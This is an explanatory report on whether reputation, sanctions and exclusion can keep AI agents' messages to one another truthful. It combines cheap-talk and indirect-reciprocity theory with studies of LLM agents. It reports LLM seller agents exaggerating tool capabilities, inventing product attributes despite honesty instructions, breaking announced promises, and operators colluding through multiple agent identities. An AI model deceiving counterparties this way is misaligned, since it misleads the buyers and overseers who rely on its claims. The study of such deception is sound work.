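# Can reputation and sanctions keep communication honest among AI agents?

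## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that acts and sends messages on someone's behalf. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and gains or loses from what the agent does. A message is anything an agent tells another about the world, its own work or its intentions. Some agents now deal with other operators' agents, making offers, promising deliveries, giving updates on jobs and complaining about third parties. Their operators often want different things, so a false message may serve an agent's own side better than a true one. Human traders have always had this problem and have handled it partly through reputation, punishment and exclusion. It is an open question whether the same remedies can keep AI agents truthful.

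In mid-2026, most communication among AI agents was still to come. For *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that hardly any were deliberately connecting agents, even across their own departments. The agents that firms did expose to outsiders mostly had narrow jobs, such as processing documents. The infrastructure for wider communication already exists, though. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, an open standard that Google released in April 2025, an agent advertises itself with an "agent card", a public file that lists its name, skills and address. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected 310 such cards. A provider can sign its card cryptographically,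 which shows who published it but not whether its claims are true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes the cards as self-claims that nobody vouches for.

This report uses one example throughout. A buyer's agent needs a software component and asks the agents of several sellers whether theirs has been tested. The buyer cannot check the answer before paying. A seller's agent wins the sale by saying "yes", whether or not that is true, and loses it by saying "no".

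### Why a free "yes" can tell the buyer nothing

The sellers' answers are what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and bind no one. Suppose 40% of the components on offer have been tested. If only those sellers' agents answered "yes", the buyer could rely on the answer. But a seller with an untested component gains nothing by answering "no" and may make the sale by answering "yes", so a purely self-interested agent also answers "yes". Every seller then gives the same answer, and a "yes" leaves the chance that a component was tested at 40%, as it was before the buyer asked. A seller that paid for testing gains nothing from it and has less reason to test next time.

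Messages are unreliable here more because the agents' interests conflict than because messages are easy to send. If the two agents only had to agree on a file format, a misunderstanding would hurt both, and messages that took no effort to send would work well.

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) built a market very close to the example. It took ten real data tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram, ran every tool on every target to learn what it could deliver, and gave each tool a seller agent that wrote its description. The sellers were instructed only to win more selections in the next round. Buyer agents then chose a tool for each of 360 questions from the descriptions alone. When Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the sellers, the descriptions came to list the same capabilities in much the same words, and buyers mostly took the first tool in the list. Their success rate on Amazon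 fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from random choice and roughly the collapse that cheap-talk theory predicts.

The other four seller models exaggerated much less, although they had the same incentive and instruction. They added some claims that the tools could not meet, but buyers did about as well as before. So an incentive to lie doesn't by itself determine whether an agent lies. But buyers can't rely much on a model's restraint, because the seller's operator picks the model and writes the instructions. Adding one sentence asking for accurate claims restrained the Gemini sellers, but operators don't have to include it.

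### Lies, errors and broken promises

A message is honest when it matches what the sender has grounds to believe or intends to do, so an honest message can still be mistaken. Suppose a seller's agent is asked whether a component has passed testing and answers "yes." The answer is a lie if the agent's own log shows that no test ran. It is an error if the log records a passed test that someone filed under the wrong version of the component. Now suppose the agent promises that testing will finish by Friday. If it means this but its operator then gives the test machines to another job, the agent has broken a promise without lying. If it planned from the start to skip the tests, the promise was a lie.

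The buyer loses money in every one of these cases, so outcomes alone are poor evidence of dishonesty. The distinction also matters for remedies, because a penalty for lying reduces the incentive to lie. Penalizing an honest error may push operators to keep better logs, but it also punishes agents for something they did not choose to do.

To tell the cases apart, Tang and colleagues checked each claim for honesty against the output record the seller had seen, and for accuracy against what the tool returned when they ran it. By the end of the Amazon runs, descriptions from the four milder models contained 0.9 to 1.6 claims each that the tool mostly failed to deliver, but at most 0.8 that the seller's own evidence contradicted. Some of the inaccuracy was therefore honest error. The Gemini sellers' final descriptions each contained 4.7 claims that the sellers' own evidence contradicted.

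*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests promises in ten-round games played by groups of five agents. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group, and then acted. The announcements were not binding and did not themselves affect payoffs. Here, an announcement that differs from the private plan is a lie, and one that matches the plan but not the final action is a broken promise. In the conditions where agents broke their announcements most often, the private plan had already described the deviation more than 90% of the time. Shi and colleagues caution that the plan is itself text the model generated and may not reflect the computation that produced the action.

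That caution bears on an old dispute over how to define deception. Intent-based definitions require that the sender meant to create a false belief, while behavioural definitions depend only on what the sender did. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents that serve different users with conflicting goals, uses a behavioural definition. Judging a message by the sender's grounds for it falls somewhere between the two. It requires a record of the information the agent had, which is often available, but no access to the agent's inner state. The word "lie", applied to an agent, describes a pattern of conduct and does not imply human-like understanding.

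### Three remedies

Suppose the buyer discovers after paying that nobody tested the component. It can stop buying from that seller, but losing one customer may not matter much to a seller with hundreds more. The remedies all work by making a lying seller lose more than that one customer.

Reputation is what others believe about an agent from its past conduct and use to decide how to treat it. For example, if a seller claims tests it had not run, the buyer's agent can enter this in a shared record, which the next buyer's agent reads before asking its own question. Treating an agent well or badly according to how it treated someone else is called indirect reciprocity. The classic models, as *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* (Giardini, Balliet and colleagues, 2021) describes them, reduce the record to an "image score", a running summary of past acts that every player can see.

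The marketplace can also hold a deposit from each seller and keep part of it if the seller lies. This is third-party punishment, a penalty imposed by someone the offence did not harm. Alternatively, the marketplace can remove the seller's agent, or the other buyers can refuse to deal with it. Both are forms of ostracism.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) sketches how reputation and sanctions could work among AI agents. When a transaction is completed, the marketplace signs a digital credential that confirms it. The seller's agent keeps the credential as proof of its track record, and a later buyer's agent verifies the signature. The credential helps the buyer only as far as the buyer trusts the marketplace that issued it. Regulators could revoke bad actors' credentials, sanction them, and expel them from the network.

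Reputation and sanctions deter a seller from lying only if it expects to lose more from the lie than the sale brings in. Buyers must also be able to recognise the same agent later, which is doubtful for software that its operator can copy, alter or rename.

### Reports are messages too

In the example, the shared record comes from buyers' agents, each of which posts a report, a message about how another agent behaved. Reports include accusations, and they are gossip when they pass to agents that did not see the conduct themselves. But a report that "this seller lied about its tests" may be as easy to send as the seller's original "yes", and a reader who was not there is no better able to check it. Reputation is supposed to keep messages honest, but it depends on reports, which are also messages whose honesty needs explaining.

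Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021), in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, point out that false reports do harm in two directions. They can give a cheat a good name, which it then uses to exploit others, or give an honest party a bad one, so that two parties who would have dealt fairly never deal at all. Wu and colleagues also model when a reporter gains by lying. The reporter has some stake in how the receiver of the gossip fares and some stake in how its target fares, and either stake can be positive, zero or negative. Its own payoff is

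E(reporter) = V(receiver) × E(receiver) + V(target) × E(target),

where each V is the size of the stake and each E a payoff. The reporter does best to be honest when the truth makes this sum larger than a falsehood would. Now put a rival seller's agent in the reporter's place. It gains when the target loses a sale and has no stake in the buyer, so it does best to call a tested component untested. A past customer that shares the new buyer's fortunes, and is indifferent to the seller's, would do best to tell the truth if the truth helps the buyer choose.

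Reports can also be false by accident. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a marketplace in which seller agents under competitive pressure invented product attributes in 63–80% of listings, even when instructed to be honest. The platform in their model never learns which attributes are real. It receives only complaints, some from misled buyers and some from satisfied buyers who complain by mistake. Suppose each round the platform lowers a seller's score by c times the complaint rate, and the score recovers a fraction ρ of the gap between it and the maximum of 1. The score of a seller that never lies but draws mistaken complaints at rate p then settles near 1 − cp/ρ, which is 0.75 when c = 1, p = 5% and ρ = 20%.

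Readers of the same reports may also disagree. *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* treats reputation as a "shared evaluation", which fits a marketplace with one public score. Under private assessment, each agent keeps its own opinion of the others. One buyer's agent may then refuse a seller for good reason, while another with a different opinion of that seller sees the refusal as bad conduct.

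Reputation and sanctions can fail in three ways. Second-order free riding means benefiting from the order that punishment brings while leaving the work of punishing to others. Every buyer gains when the marketplace fines a lying seller, but each would rather another buyer did the work of proving the case. False accusation is a report that an innocent agent broke a rule, made either by mistake or to harm that agent, as when a rival tells buyers that a tested component is untested. Collusion is agents secretly acting together, as when two sellers' agents vouch for each other's tests.

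Colluding agents may all belong to one operator. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) models a deceptive operator who runs several seller identities, each with its own reputation and writing style, all selling poor goods as better ones. Reid and colleagues raise the same worry about planned registries that would score agents using reports from the agent population, since those agents can also inflate or skew the scores.

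### What the evidence can show

Formal theory can establish whether honesty could survive under given payoffs and information, but not whether actual agents behave as the model assumes. Laboratory experiments with people help identify causes, because researchers change one rule, such as whether gossip is possible, and observe what participants do when real money is at stake. However, people also feel shame and have habits of honesty, and agents may have no equivalent. Experiments with language-model agents study the right kind of subject, but their results can depend heavily on the model and the wording of the instructions, as the gap between Tang and colleagues' sellers suggests. Rating systems in use involve real stakes and real attempts at manipulation, but outsiders seldom know which ratings are true.

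A larger difficulty with all four is that most of these studies measure either cooperation (whether participants give something up to help others) or rule-following. Only some measure truthfulness, which requires a record of the facts to compare with the message. Many of the studies on reputation also assume that reports are honest. Giardini and colleagues found that almost all models and experiments assume truthful gossip, and that most of the experiments either only threaten participants with gossip or give them no reason to lie. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* states that explanations linking gossip to cooperation hold only if the gossip carries real information. If a study assumes honest reports, its finding that reputation sustains cooperation is not evidence that reputation sustains honesty.

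Treating dishonesty as a little random noise doesn't help much. According to Giardini and colleagues, reputation systems can withstand a fixed rate of error but are vulnerable to strategic lying. In the model from *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, strategic deception makes cooperation collapse.

Agents can cooperate almost perfectly and still be untruthful almost all the time. In one of Shi and colleagues' games, diners split a bill equally. Each is tempted to order the expensive dish, but all do better if everyone orders the cheap one. Agents running on Meta's Llama-4-Maverick ordered the cheap dish almost every time, yet they broke their announcements in 98.4% of trials because they kept announcing the expensive one. A study that counted only orders would have rated the group near-perfect and missed the false announcements.

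Simulated markets avoid that problem when they record the true quality of the goods, because each advertisement can then be checked against it. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), for example, a seller can advertise high quality and deliver low, and the buyer finds out only after paying.

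## Theory of when a liar loses more than the lie earns

### How much free talk can convey in one meeting

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send, can convey when two parties meet once and want somewhat different things. The sender knows a number that matters to both and sends a message about it. The receiver then chooses an action. Both want a higher action when the number is higher, but the sender always wants a slightly higher action than the receiver does.

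Suppose a seller's agent knows how much capacity a buyer needs, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units. The buyer wants exactly that amount. The agent wants the buyer to take 10 units more, but not 50 more, because then the buyer would cancel. If the buyer believed exact figures, the agent would add 10 to every one, so the buyer can't rely on them. A vaguer message can still be honest. Suppose the agent says only whether the need is below or above 30, and the buyer takes the middle of that range, 15 or 65 units. If the buyer needs exactly 30, the agent would like to sell 40, which is 25 away from both amounts, so it has no preference between the two messages. For any smaller need it prefers the buyer to take 15, and for any larger need 65, so it tells the truth.

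Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of their model, the sender reveals only which interval the number lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in one of the proofs, and the theorem still holds.) The closer the two parties' interests, the finer the intervals can be. In the capacity example, a seller that wanted fewer than about 8 extra units could use three intervals, and one that wanted 25 or more could convey nothing.

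The question about testing is a harder case because every seller wants the same response, a purchase. *Signaling Games* (2007) explains that cheap talk can affect the receiver's actions only if different senders want different responses. So rewording the question can't make a "yes" informative in a single meeting.

### Credibility that a sender builds and then spends

Repeated meetings give a sender a reputation to lose. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an agent that must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The other may be a friend or an enemy, and because both would claim to be friends, the agent can tell them apart only by their conduct. A sender becomes credible by repeatedly supplying accurate and valuable information. But an enemy has a reason to do this too, because it gains more from a lie once the receiver trusts it. The theory also describes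 when an enemy gains more by lying than by keeping its reputation.

How much a clean record proves therefore depends on how often an enemy would have lied by now. Suppose half of all sellers are enemies, and that enemies answer truthfully 80% of the time in small early deals. Ten true answers then raise the chance that a seller is a friend from 50% to 90%. If enemies always tell the truth while the stakes are small, the chance stays at 50% after ten true answers or a thousand. A buyer that relies on such a record to place its largest order yet gives an enemy the chance to lie that it was waiting for.

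### The honesty condition

A short calculation shows when a purely self-interested seller would rather stay honest. Suppose the seller earns v in each period it is trusted, plus an extra g in any period it lies. It weights next period's earnings by δ, a number between 0 and 1 that reflects impatience and the chance that its business ends. The market permanently excludes the seller with probability p after a lie and q after an honest message, and an excluded seller earns nothing.

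Let V be the value of good standing to a seller that always tells the truth. It collects v now, and with probability 1 − q it enters the next period in the same position:

V = v + δ(1 − q)V, which gives V = v / (1 − δ(1 − q)).

If it lies once and is honest afterwards, it gets v + g + δ(1 − p)V. If it tells the truth throughout, it gets v + δ(1 − q)V. Honesty pays when the second amount is at least as large as the first:

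g ≤ (p − q)δV.

The right-hand side is the extra risk of exclusion from telling a lie, multiplied by the future business the liar would lose if excluded. Checking a single lie is enough, because if one lie is unprofitable, a series of them is too.

Now let a lie earn ten times what a period of trust is worth (g = 10, v = 1), with δ = 0.95.

| Chance of wrongful exclusion per period (q) | Value of good standing (V) | Chance of exclusion after a lie needed to deter it (p) | Largest gain from lying that certain exclusion deters |
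|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 53% | 19.0 |
| 1% | 16.8 | 64% | 15.8 |
| 2% | 14.5 | 75% | 13.5 |
| 5% | 10.3 | no rate suffices | 9.3 |

Even a low rate of wrongful exclusion makes lying much harder to deter. It narrows the gap between p and q, so honesty protects the seller less. It also lowers V, because a seller that expects to lose its place anyway has less to lose by lying. Here, when q rises from 0 to 2%, the required p rises from 53% to 75%. The narrower gap accounts for 2 of those points and the fall in V for the other 20. Once q passes about 4.3%, even certain exclusion doesn't deter the lie.

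The last column gives a numerical example of Sobel's point about cashing in. With q at 2% and certain exclusion, a seller stays honest through hundreds of sales on which a lie would earn 10. It then lies on an unexpected order where a lie would earn 14, which the buyer could not have predicted from its record on the ordinary sales.

A deposit can help where exclusion alone fails. If the seller also forfeits a deposit F when the market excludes it, the condition becomes g ≤ (p − q)(F + δV). Honest sellers sometimes forfeit the deposit too, so V falls to (v − qF) / (1 − δ(1 − q)). With q at 5%, a deposit of 5 makes the lie deterrable, though only if p reaches about 86%. (This ignores interest on the deposit.)

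### What has to happen before a liar loses its place

The value of p depends on several things happening in sequence. Someone has to find out that nobody tested the component, which may never happen if the component doesn't fail. Someone then has to show that the seller knew this and was not misled by a misfiled log. The evidence has to identify the right agent, which is harder if several agents handled the sale or the seller can return under a new name. The finding then has to reach the buyers that would otherwise deal with the seller, and they have to act on it.

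If each of these four steps succeeds 85% of the time, independently of the others, p is 0.85⁴, or 52%, slightly below the 53% needed when the market never excludes an honest seller. Reaching the 75% needed when q is 2% requires each step to succeed about 93% of the time. A marketplace that detects false claims very well may therefore still deter few lies if it traces them poorly.

Efforts to raise p can also raise q. Suppose 5% of honest answers turn out to be mistaken and the marketplace discovers every false answer. If it excludes the seller each time, it catches every liar but sets q at 5%, and at that level lying pays even if every liar is caught. If it first reads the seller's logs and clears four out of five of the honestly mistaken, q falls to 1% and lying stops paying when p is at least 64%. The marketplace could then let a third of the liars go and still deter more lying than it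 would by excluding the seller after every false answer.

The last step, passing the finding on, depends on who talks to whom. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) studies which networks allow repeated play to sustain good outcomes for everyone when players can observe and communicate with only their neighbours. Its subject is cooperation, not truthful messages. A report may have to pass through intermediaries who might alter it, and the communication protocol has to account for that. If a buyer's agent can learn of a lie only through the liar's business partners, it may never learn of it.

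### The last round

The only penalty in the honesty condition is the loss of future business. If everyone knows which round is the last, the seller has no future business to lose in that round, so it lies for any positive g and buyers ignore its "yes". The seller therefore has no trust to lose in the round before, so it lies there too, and buyers should expect that. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

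*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a donation game, in which one agent can give up c to provide another with a larger benefit b, and no pair meets twice. With a known number of rounds, the only equilibrium that holds up at every stage is for nobody ever to help, even if everyone sees every act. With no last round and public records, helping can be sustained if δ ≥ c/b, where δ is the weight agents give the next round relative to the present one. If a helper gives up 2 to provide a benefit of 5, for example, δ must be at least 0.4. This result concerns cooperation. The paper extends it to records made of gossip, but in its example recipients report truthfully.

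Real players do seem to acquire reputations in games with a known end. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, explained this by adding a little uncertainty about players' payoffs. In the market example, if buyers think a seller might be honest by nature, even an unscrupulous seller gains by acting honestly for a while. Honesty can then last through the early rounds, though it is likely to break down near the end.

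A higher chance of closing can also make lying worthwhile, even without a fixed end date. If the chance that the business closes rises from 5% to 10% a period, δ falls from 0.95 to 0.9 and V halves from 20 to 10, even with no wrongful exclusions. A liar that is certain to be caught then loses only 9, less than the 10 it gains. With AI agents, a further problem is that the operator may know the closing date when the buyers don't. For example, an operator that plans to retire its agent on Friday may be the only one who knows which round is the last.

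### Universal distrust is also an equilibrium

The honesty condition shows that buyers' trust can last, but not how it begins. If buyers ignore everything sellers tell them, neither good standing nor a lie earns a seller anything. Sellers then have no reason to choose their words carefully, and buyers are right not to listen. *Communication and Common Interest* describes the same circle, in which widespread lying makes it pointless to listen and, without listeners, there is no reason to talk. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and it exists even when the two sides' interests are identical. Zhu and colleagues' donation game has a similar equilibrium, in which nobody helps, regardless of the gossip they hear.

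Distrust can keep even a seller that never breaks its word from making any sales. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) models a firm that announces before each sale whether it will put in high or low effort. Later customers see whether it kept its word. The firm may be an honest type, which always does what it announces, or an opportunist. In one equilibrium, customers take a promise of high effort as a sign of an opportunist. The honest firm gains nothing by making the promise, so it announces low effort, delivers it and sells nothing. Customers never see an honest firm promise high effort, so nothing corrects their belief.

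A little randomness removes this trap. Suppose that each period has a small chance that only high effort is possible, perhaps because an inspector is visiting, and a small chance that only low effort is. Honest firms now sometimes have to promise high effort. Each time a firm keeps a promise that customers doubted, they think it more likely that the firm is honest, so this can happen only a limited number of times before they start to believe its promises. In the paper's example, effort is cheap in 80% of periods and each restriction occurs in 1%. A very patient firm then earns at least about 0.78 per period in every equilibrium, whereas without the restrictions it might earn zero.

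The theorem guarantees the firm's earnings but doesn't guarantee that its promises are true, and it applies to opportunists too. Still, it suggests that in a new market where nobody trusts anyone, the marketplace could test a few randomly chosen components itself. Some honest sellers could then answer "yes" and have later buyers see that the answer was true.

### Cheap signals and the price of a false one

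Biologists faced the same problem with animal signals, and for decades their leading answer was that a signal stays honest only if it is a burden to produce, like a peacock's tail. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, argue instead that the penalty for sending a false signal keeps signals honest, and that true signals need not burden the sender at all. In their simplest model, an animal can claim any quality up to its real one without penalty, but dies if it claims more. Every animal then signals its true quality and suffers no loss.

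Lachmann and colleagues give the example of the male sparrow's black bib, which advertises fighting ability and takes almost no resources to grow. Other sparrows can check the signal by coming closer or starting a fight, and they attack birds whose bibs exaggerate. A peahen can't check a peacock's signal this way, because the genetic quality she is choosing shows only later, in her offspring. Lachmann and colleagues therefore predict that signals will burden the sender little where interests coincide or receivers can verify the claim, and heavily elsewhere. On this view, human language works like the sparrow's bib, because words take little effort to produce and listeners punish liars.

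When receivers penalize lies, senders can't easily reduce the penalty themselves. This is an advantage over signals that are honest only because they are hard to produce, since senders gain by finding easier ways to produce them, and the signals may then stop being reliable. For AI agents, this counts against treating long or elaborate messages as evidence of sincerity, because such messages keep getting easier to generate.

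Lachmann and colleagues name three situations in which people might still need costly signals: one-time dealings, claims that nobody can verify, and lies that earn more than the expected punishment. A buyer who can rerun a test can verify the claim that a component passed it, but not a general claim such as "Our engineers are careful."

Social punishment discourages lies that hurt the listener, but not other lies, including those that hurt only third parties. In Lachmann and colleagues' example, a dealer sells a used car that does 20 miles per gallon. A buyer who was told it does 30 will be angry and may sue or tell others, while a buyer who was told 10 will probably do nothing, though that claim was just as false.

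Lachmann and colleagues call the argument a sketch and say that a full account would need to explain why punishment is itself stable. A sparrow that attacks a cheat risks injury, while the other sparrows benefit without fighting.

### When checking is imperfect

Lachmann and colleagues also point out that receivers who misread honest signals will punish honest senders. Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, calculate the resulting loss in a market much like the running example. Each period, a seller meets a new customer and recommends buying or not buying an item whose quality only the seller knows. One item in three is good, and a sale is worth 1 to the seller. The customer then leaves a public review, which is right with probability r. After a bad review, later customers ignore the seller for a while.

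If a lie earns a seller 1 and only a fraction r of lies draw a bad review, the seller must lose 1/r during the period of disbelief for lying to be deterred. Nobody lies in this equilibrium, but sellers are still punished because honest recommendations draw mistaken bad reviews with probability 1 − r. An honest seller therefore loses (1 − r)/r on average for each good item it recommends. That is a ninth of its earnings if 90% of reviews are right, and a third if 75% are right.

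Best and Quigley show that reading many reviews together, which averages out errors, doesn't solve this when each customer buys only once and sees the full history. A customer believes today's recommendation only if a lie today would bring enough punishment, so each sale needs its own threat of punishment. Their solution is an intermediary that hides most of the history by showing customers only a "good" or "bad" rating. It reviews the seller's record after a long run of sales and doesn't tell customers when the next review is due.

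Suppose the intermediary looks at 1,000 reviews at a time, of which 10% are wrong, and withdraws the good rating if at least 130 are bad. An honest seller expects about 100 bad reviews and fails roughly once in a thousand tests. A seller that lies in 5% of its sales expects 140 and fails about five times in six. But a seller that lies in 2% of its sales fails only about 9% of the time, so some lying remains. Customers accept this because they can't tell which sales are affected and the recommendations are good on average.

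Hiding the details can also serve the seller at the buyers' expense. In the published version, *Persuasion for the long run*, coarse ratings can support any pattern of communication that the seller prefers to one-shot cheap talk, and no costly punishment is needed. In the 2017 example, one such pattern has the seller recommend every good item and half of the bad ones. Customers who follow that advice get a good item half the time and on average gain nothing. So a rating with a lenient threshold may keep customers buying while the seller lies regularly.

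Best and Quigley see some support for their model in a 2002 rule that made US brokerages publish the overall distribution of their recommendations. The share of "buy" recommendations fell from 60% to 42%, and prices responded more to those that remained. That suggests investors found the advice more credible, though neither change shows whether it was truer.

Better records don't always end lying either. In *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei, 2020), receivers can compare every past message with the truth but don't know how much the sender dislikes lying. Say 40% of items are good, a sale is worth 1 to the seller, and buyers think the seller may dislike each lie as much as losing 0.9. A very patient seller that doesn't mind lying at all can then earn up to about 0.77 per period, compared with 0.40 if buyers knew it didn't mind. It lies, tells the truth until trust recovers,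 and lies again. The 0.77 comes from the seller's best equilibrium and is not a forecast. Buyers face similar uncertainty when they don't know which model runs a seller's agent, since some of the seller models that Tang and colleagues tested exaggerated far more than others.

All of these penalties also depend on buyers carrying them out. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, consider a receiver with only one possible source of information, such as a minister who depends on a permanent official. A threat to ignore the official forever after one lie would secure full honesty if the official believed it. But after a lie, both would be better off reconciling, and the official knows that. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that once the two can renegotiate, the receiver can't get close to its best outcome. It may still get the truth, but only by not using the information entirely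 to its own advantage. A buyer in this position might pay a premium or sometimes accept a component that isn't quite what it wanted. Where many sellers offer the same component, a buyer loses little by dropping one, so the threat of exclusion is easier to believe.

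## Models of how agents judge one another and who pays to punish

A threat to exclude liars works only if other agents judge correctly who deserves exclusion and act on that judgement even when doing so leaves them worse off. Theorists have studied both problems mostly with one small game that involves no communication.

### The donation game and the rules for judging a donor

The donation game from the previous section measures cooperation rather than truthfulness. A donor either gives up c to give a recipient a larger benefit b, or refuses. The two won't meet again, so a selfish donor helps only if helping makes other agents more likely to help it later. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* points out that many studies of the game assume everyone learns what each donor did.

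*Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) proposed the simplest rule for judging donors. A donor's score goes up when it helps and down when it refuses, whoever the recipient was, and donors help only agents with good scores.

Suppose, for example, that helping takes c = 2 points from the helper and gives b = 5 to the recipient. Agent X is a cheat that has refused to help a deserving agent. Agent Y then meets X and refuses to help it, as the rule requires. Agent Z sees only that Y refused someone, so it lowers Y's score and refuses to help Y in the next round. Y saved 2 points by refusing X but lost the 5 it would have gained from Z's help, so it would have done better to help X. If every agent works this out, cheats will keep receiving help.

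The problem arises only when agents refuse to help one another. Donors that mean to help sometimes fail to, so there is always somebody with a bad score to refuse. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports that later theoretical work found image scoring can't keep cooperation stable once such errors occur.

The remedy is to consider whom the donor refused. Under a standing rule, a refusal is bad only if the agent refused was in good standing, so Z needs to know X's record as well as Y's action. *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) compares four such rules. The table gives the reputation each rule assigns to a donor.

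| Rule | Helped a good agent | Refused a good agent | Helped a bad agent | Refused a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched systematically for rules that sustain cooperation despite errors and found eight, called the "leading eight". Their rules may also depend on the donor's own reputation, which makes eight possible cases. The leading eight are identical in five of these cases. Any donor becomes good by helping a good agent and bad by refusing one, and a good donor that refuses a bad agent stays good. Each of the other three cases can be judged good or bad, which gives 2³ = 8 rules. Simple standing and stern judging are among them. Image scoring and shunning are not, because both penalise Y for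 refusing X.

### How much the future has to count

The previous section gave the condition that Zhu and colleagues proved for this game, that helping can last if δ ≥ c/b, where δ is the weight on the next round. The reason is short. In their version agents alternate between the two roles, so a donor that helps now, and goes on helping, receives

−c + δb − δ²c + δ³b − … = (δb − c) / (1 − δ²).

A donor that refuses to help gets nothing now and nothing later. Helping is at least as good as refusing when δb ≥ c, meaning that the discounted benefit of being helped next round is at least as large as what the donor gives up by helping now. If only the two parties see what the donor did and nobody reports it, refusing does not reduce the help the donor gets later, and Zhu and colleagues prove that nobody ever helps.

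Their proof for public records relies on the threat that after a single visible refusal, everybody will refuse everybody else forever. This works in theory because no refusal ever happens, but one accidental refusal would end all cooperation.

For records made of gossip, the proof uses a milder rule. Recipients truthfully report "helped" or "refused", and donors refuse any agent that has ever had a bad report. Taken literally, this rule has the same fault as image scoring, because a donor that refuses an agent with a bad report gets a bad report too. With c = 2, b = 5 and δ = 0.95, refusing loses the donor about 28 in future payoffs, so it would rather help the cheat. The proof shows that donors prefer to help agents with clean records, but not that they prefer to refuse the others. Judging by standing removes this fault, because everyone can then see that the refused agent deserved it.

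In the gossip proof, recipients also have no positive reason to tell the truth, because their own payoff is the same whatever they report about the donor. A small favour from the donor, or a small gain from damaging a rival, would be enough to make them lie.

### When every agent keeps its own opinion

The leading eight were designed for public reputations, which everyone shares. Under private assessment, one mistake can spread even when nobody cheats. Suppose agent V misreads one act and concludes that X is bad, while everyone else thinks X is good. When V meets X, it refuses to cooperate. V considers this a just punishment, but observers see V refuse a good agent and conclude that V is bad. If one of them then refuses V in front of an agent that missed the incident and still thinks well of V, that agent judges the observer to be bad too. Pires (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Agents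 in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, calls this the punishment dilemma. Without gossip, agents can't easily agree on whether a refusal was exploitation or punishment.

A small calculation shows how fast opinions can come apart. It uses the equations of Pires and Santos without their artificial agent. Every agent helps exactly those it thinks good, and observers apply stern judging but record the wrong verdict 1% of the time. Let x be the share of opinions that are "bad". An observer misjudges a donor when the two disagree about the recipient, which happens with probability 2x(1 − x). So after everyone has judged everyone once more, the share is

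x′ = 0.01 + 0.98 × 2x(1 − x).

While the share of bad opinions, x, is small, it roughly doubles with each round of judging. Starting from complete agreement, it reaches 1% after one round, 13% after four and 46% after seven, then settles at 50%. By then reputations are random, so an agent that never helps looks as good as one that always does.

Simple standing does much better on this test. A donor loses its good reputation with an observer only if the observer thinks the recipient good while the donor thinks it bad, so there is no factor of 2, and the share of bad opinions settles at 9%. A constant refuser is still easy to recognise, since 90% of opinions about it are bad. The weakness is that an agent that helps everyone, including cheats, avoids these disagreements, and only 1% of opinions about it are bad. With c = 2 and b = 5, it earns 2.95 over one turn as donor and one as recipient,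 while an agent that refuses cheats earns 2.73. If agents copy whoever earns more, the group drifts towards helping everyone, and then refusing everyone earns the most.

Full simulations give similar results. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) found that most of the leading eight stop being stable when agents judge privately and sometimes misperceive. Even when one of the rules evolved, frequent errors could reduce cooperation considerably. The rules also recover from a single disagreement at different speeds. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* attributes this mainly to how a rule judges a good agent that helps a bad one, the only case in the table where simple standing and stern judging differ.

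Gossip can restore agreement when agents' opinions of one another diverge. In *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2024) let agents compare opinions with random peers or consult a single source. They derive the minimum amount of gossip needed to create enough agreement for cooperation to last. In their model, biased gossip can help or hinder cooperation, depending on the direction and size of the bias.

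But cooperation in these models depends more on agreement than on accuracy. Suppose a rival persuades the rest of a 100-agent group that one innocent member is a cheat. They all refuse to help it and regard one another's refusals as justified, so no dispute follows. Even if the outcast stops helping too, 98% of possible pairings still end in help. The group would look successful if judged only by its cooperation rate, although its shared opinion of that member is false.

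### An artificial agent with one opinion

Pires and Santos asked whether an artificial agent could ease the punishment dilemma. In their model, a population of simulated people adapts over time and sometimes plays with an artificial agent whose strategy is fixed. The artificial agent may represent many copies that share one set of opinions. The simulated people judge it only by whether it helped, not by whom it helped, which is roughly how earlier research found that real people judge machines.

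Cooperation rose under most of the rules even when only a small fraction of interactions involved this agent. Pires explains that the agent has to discriminate, helping good agents and refusing bad ones. Observers then see more interactions that they can interpret in the same way, which widens the reputation gap between agents that always refuse and everyone else. In a companion model with public reputations, artificial agents that helped everybody encouraged people to refuse, and those that refused everybody could eliminate cooperation.

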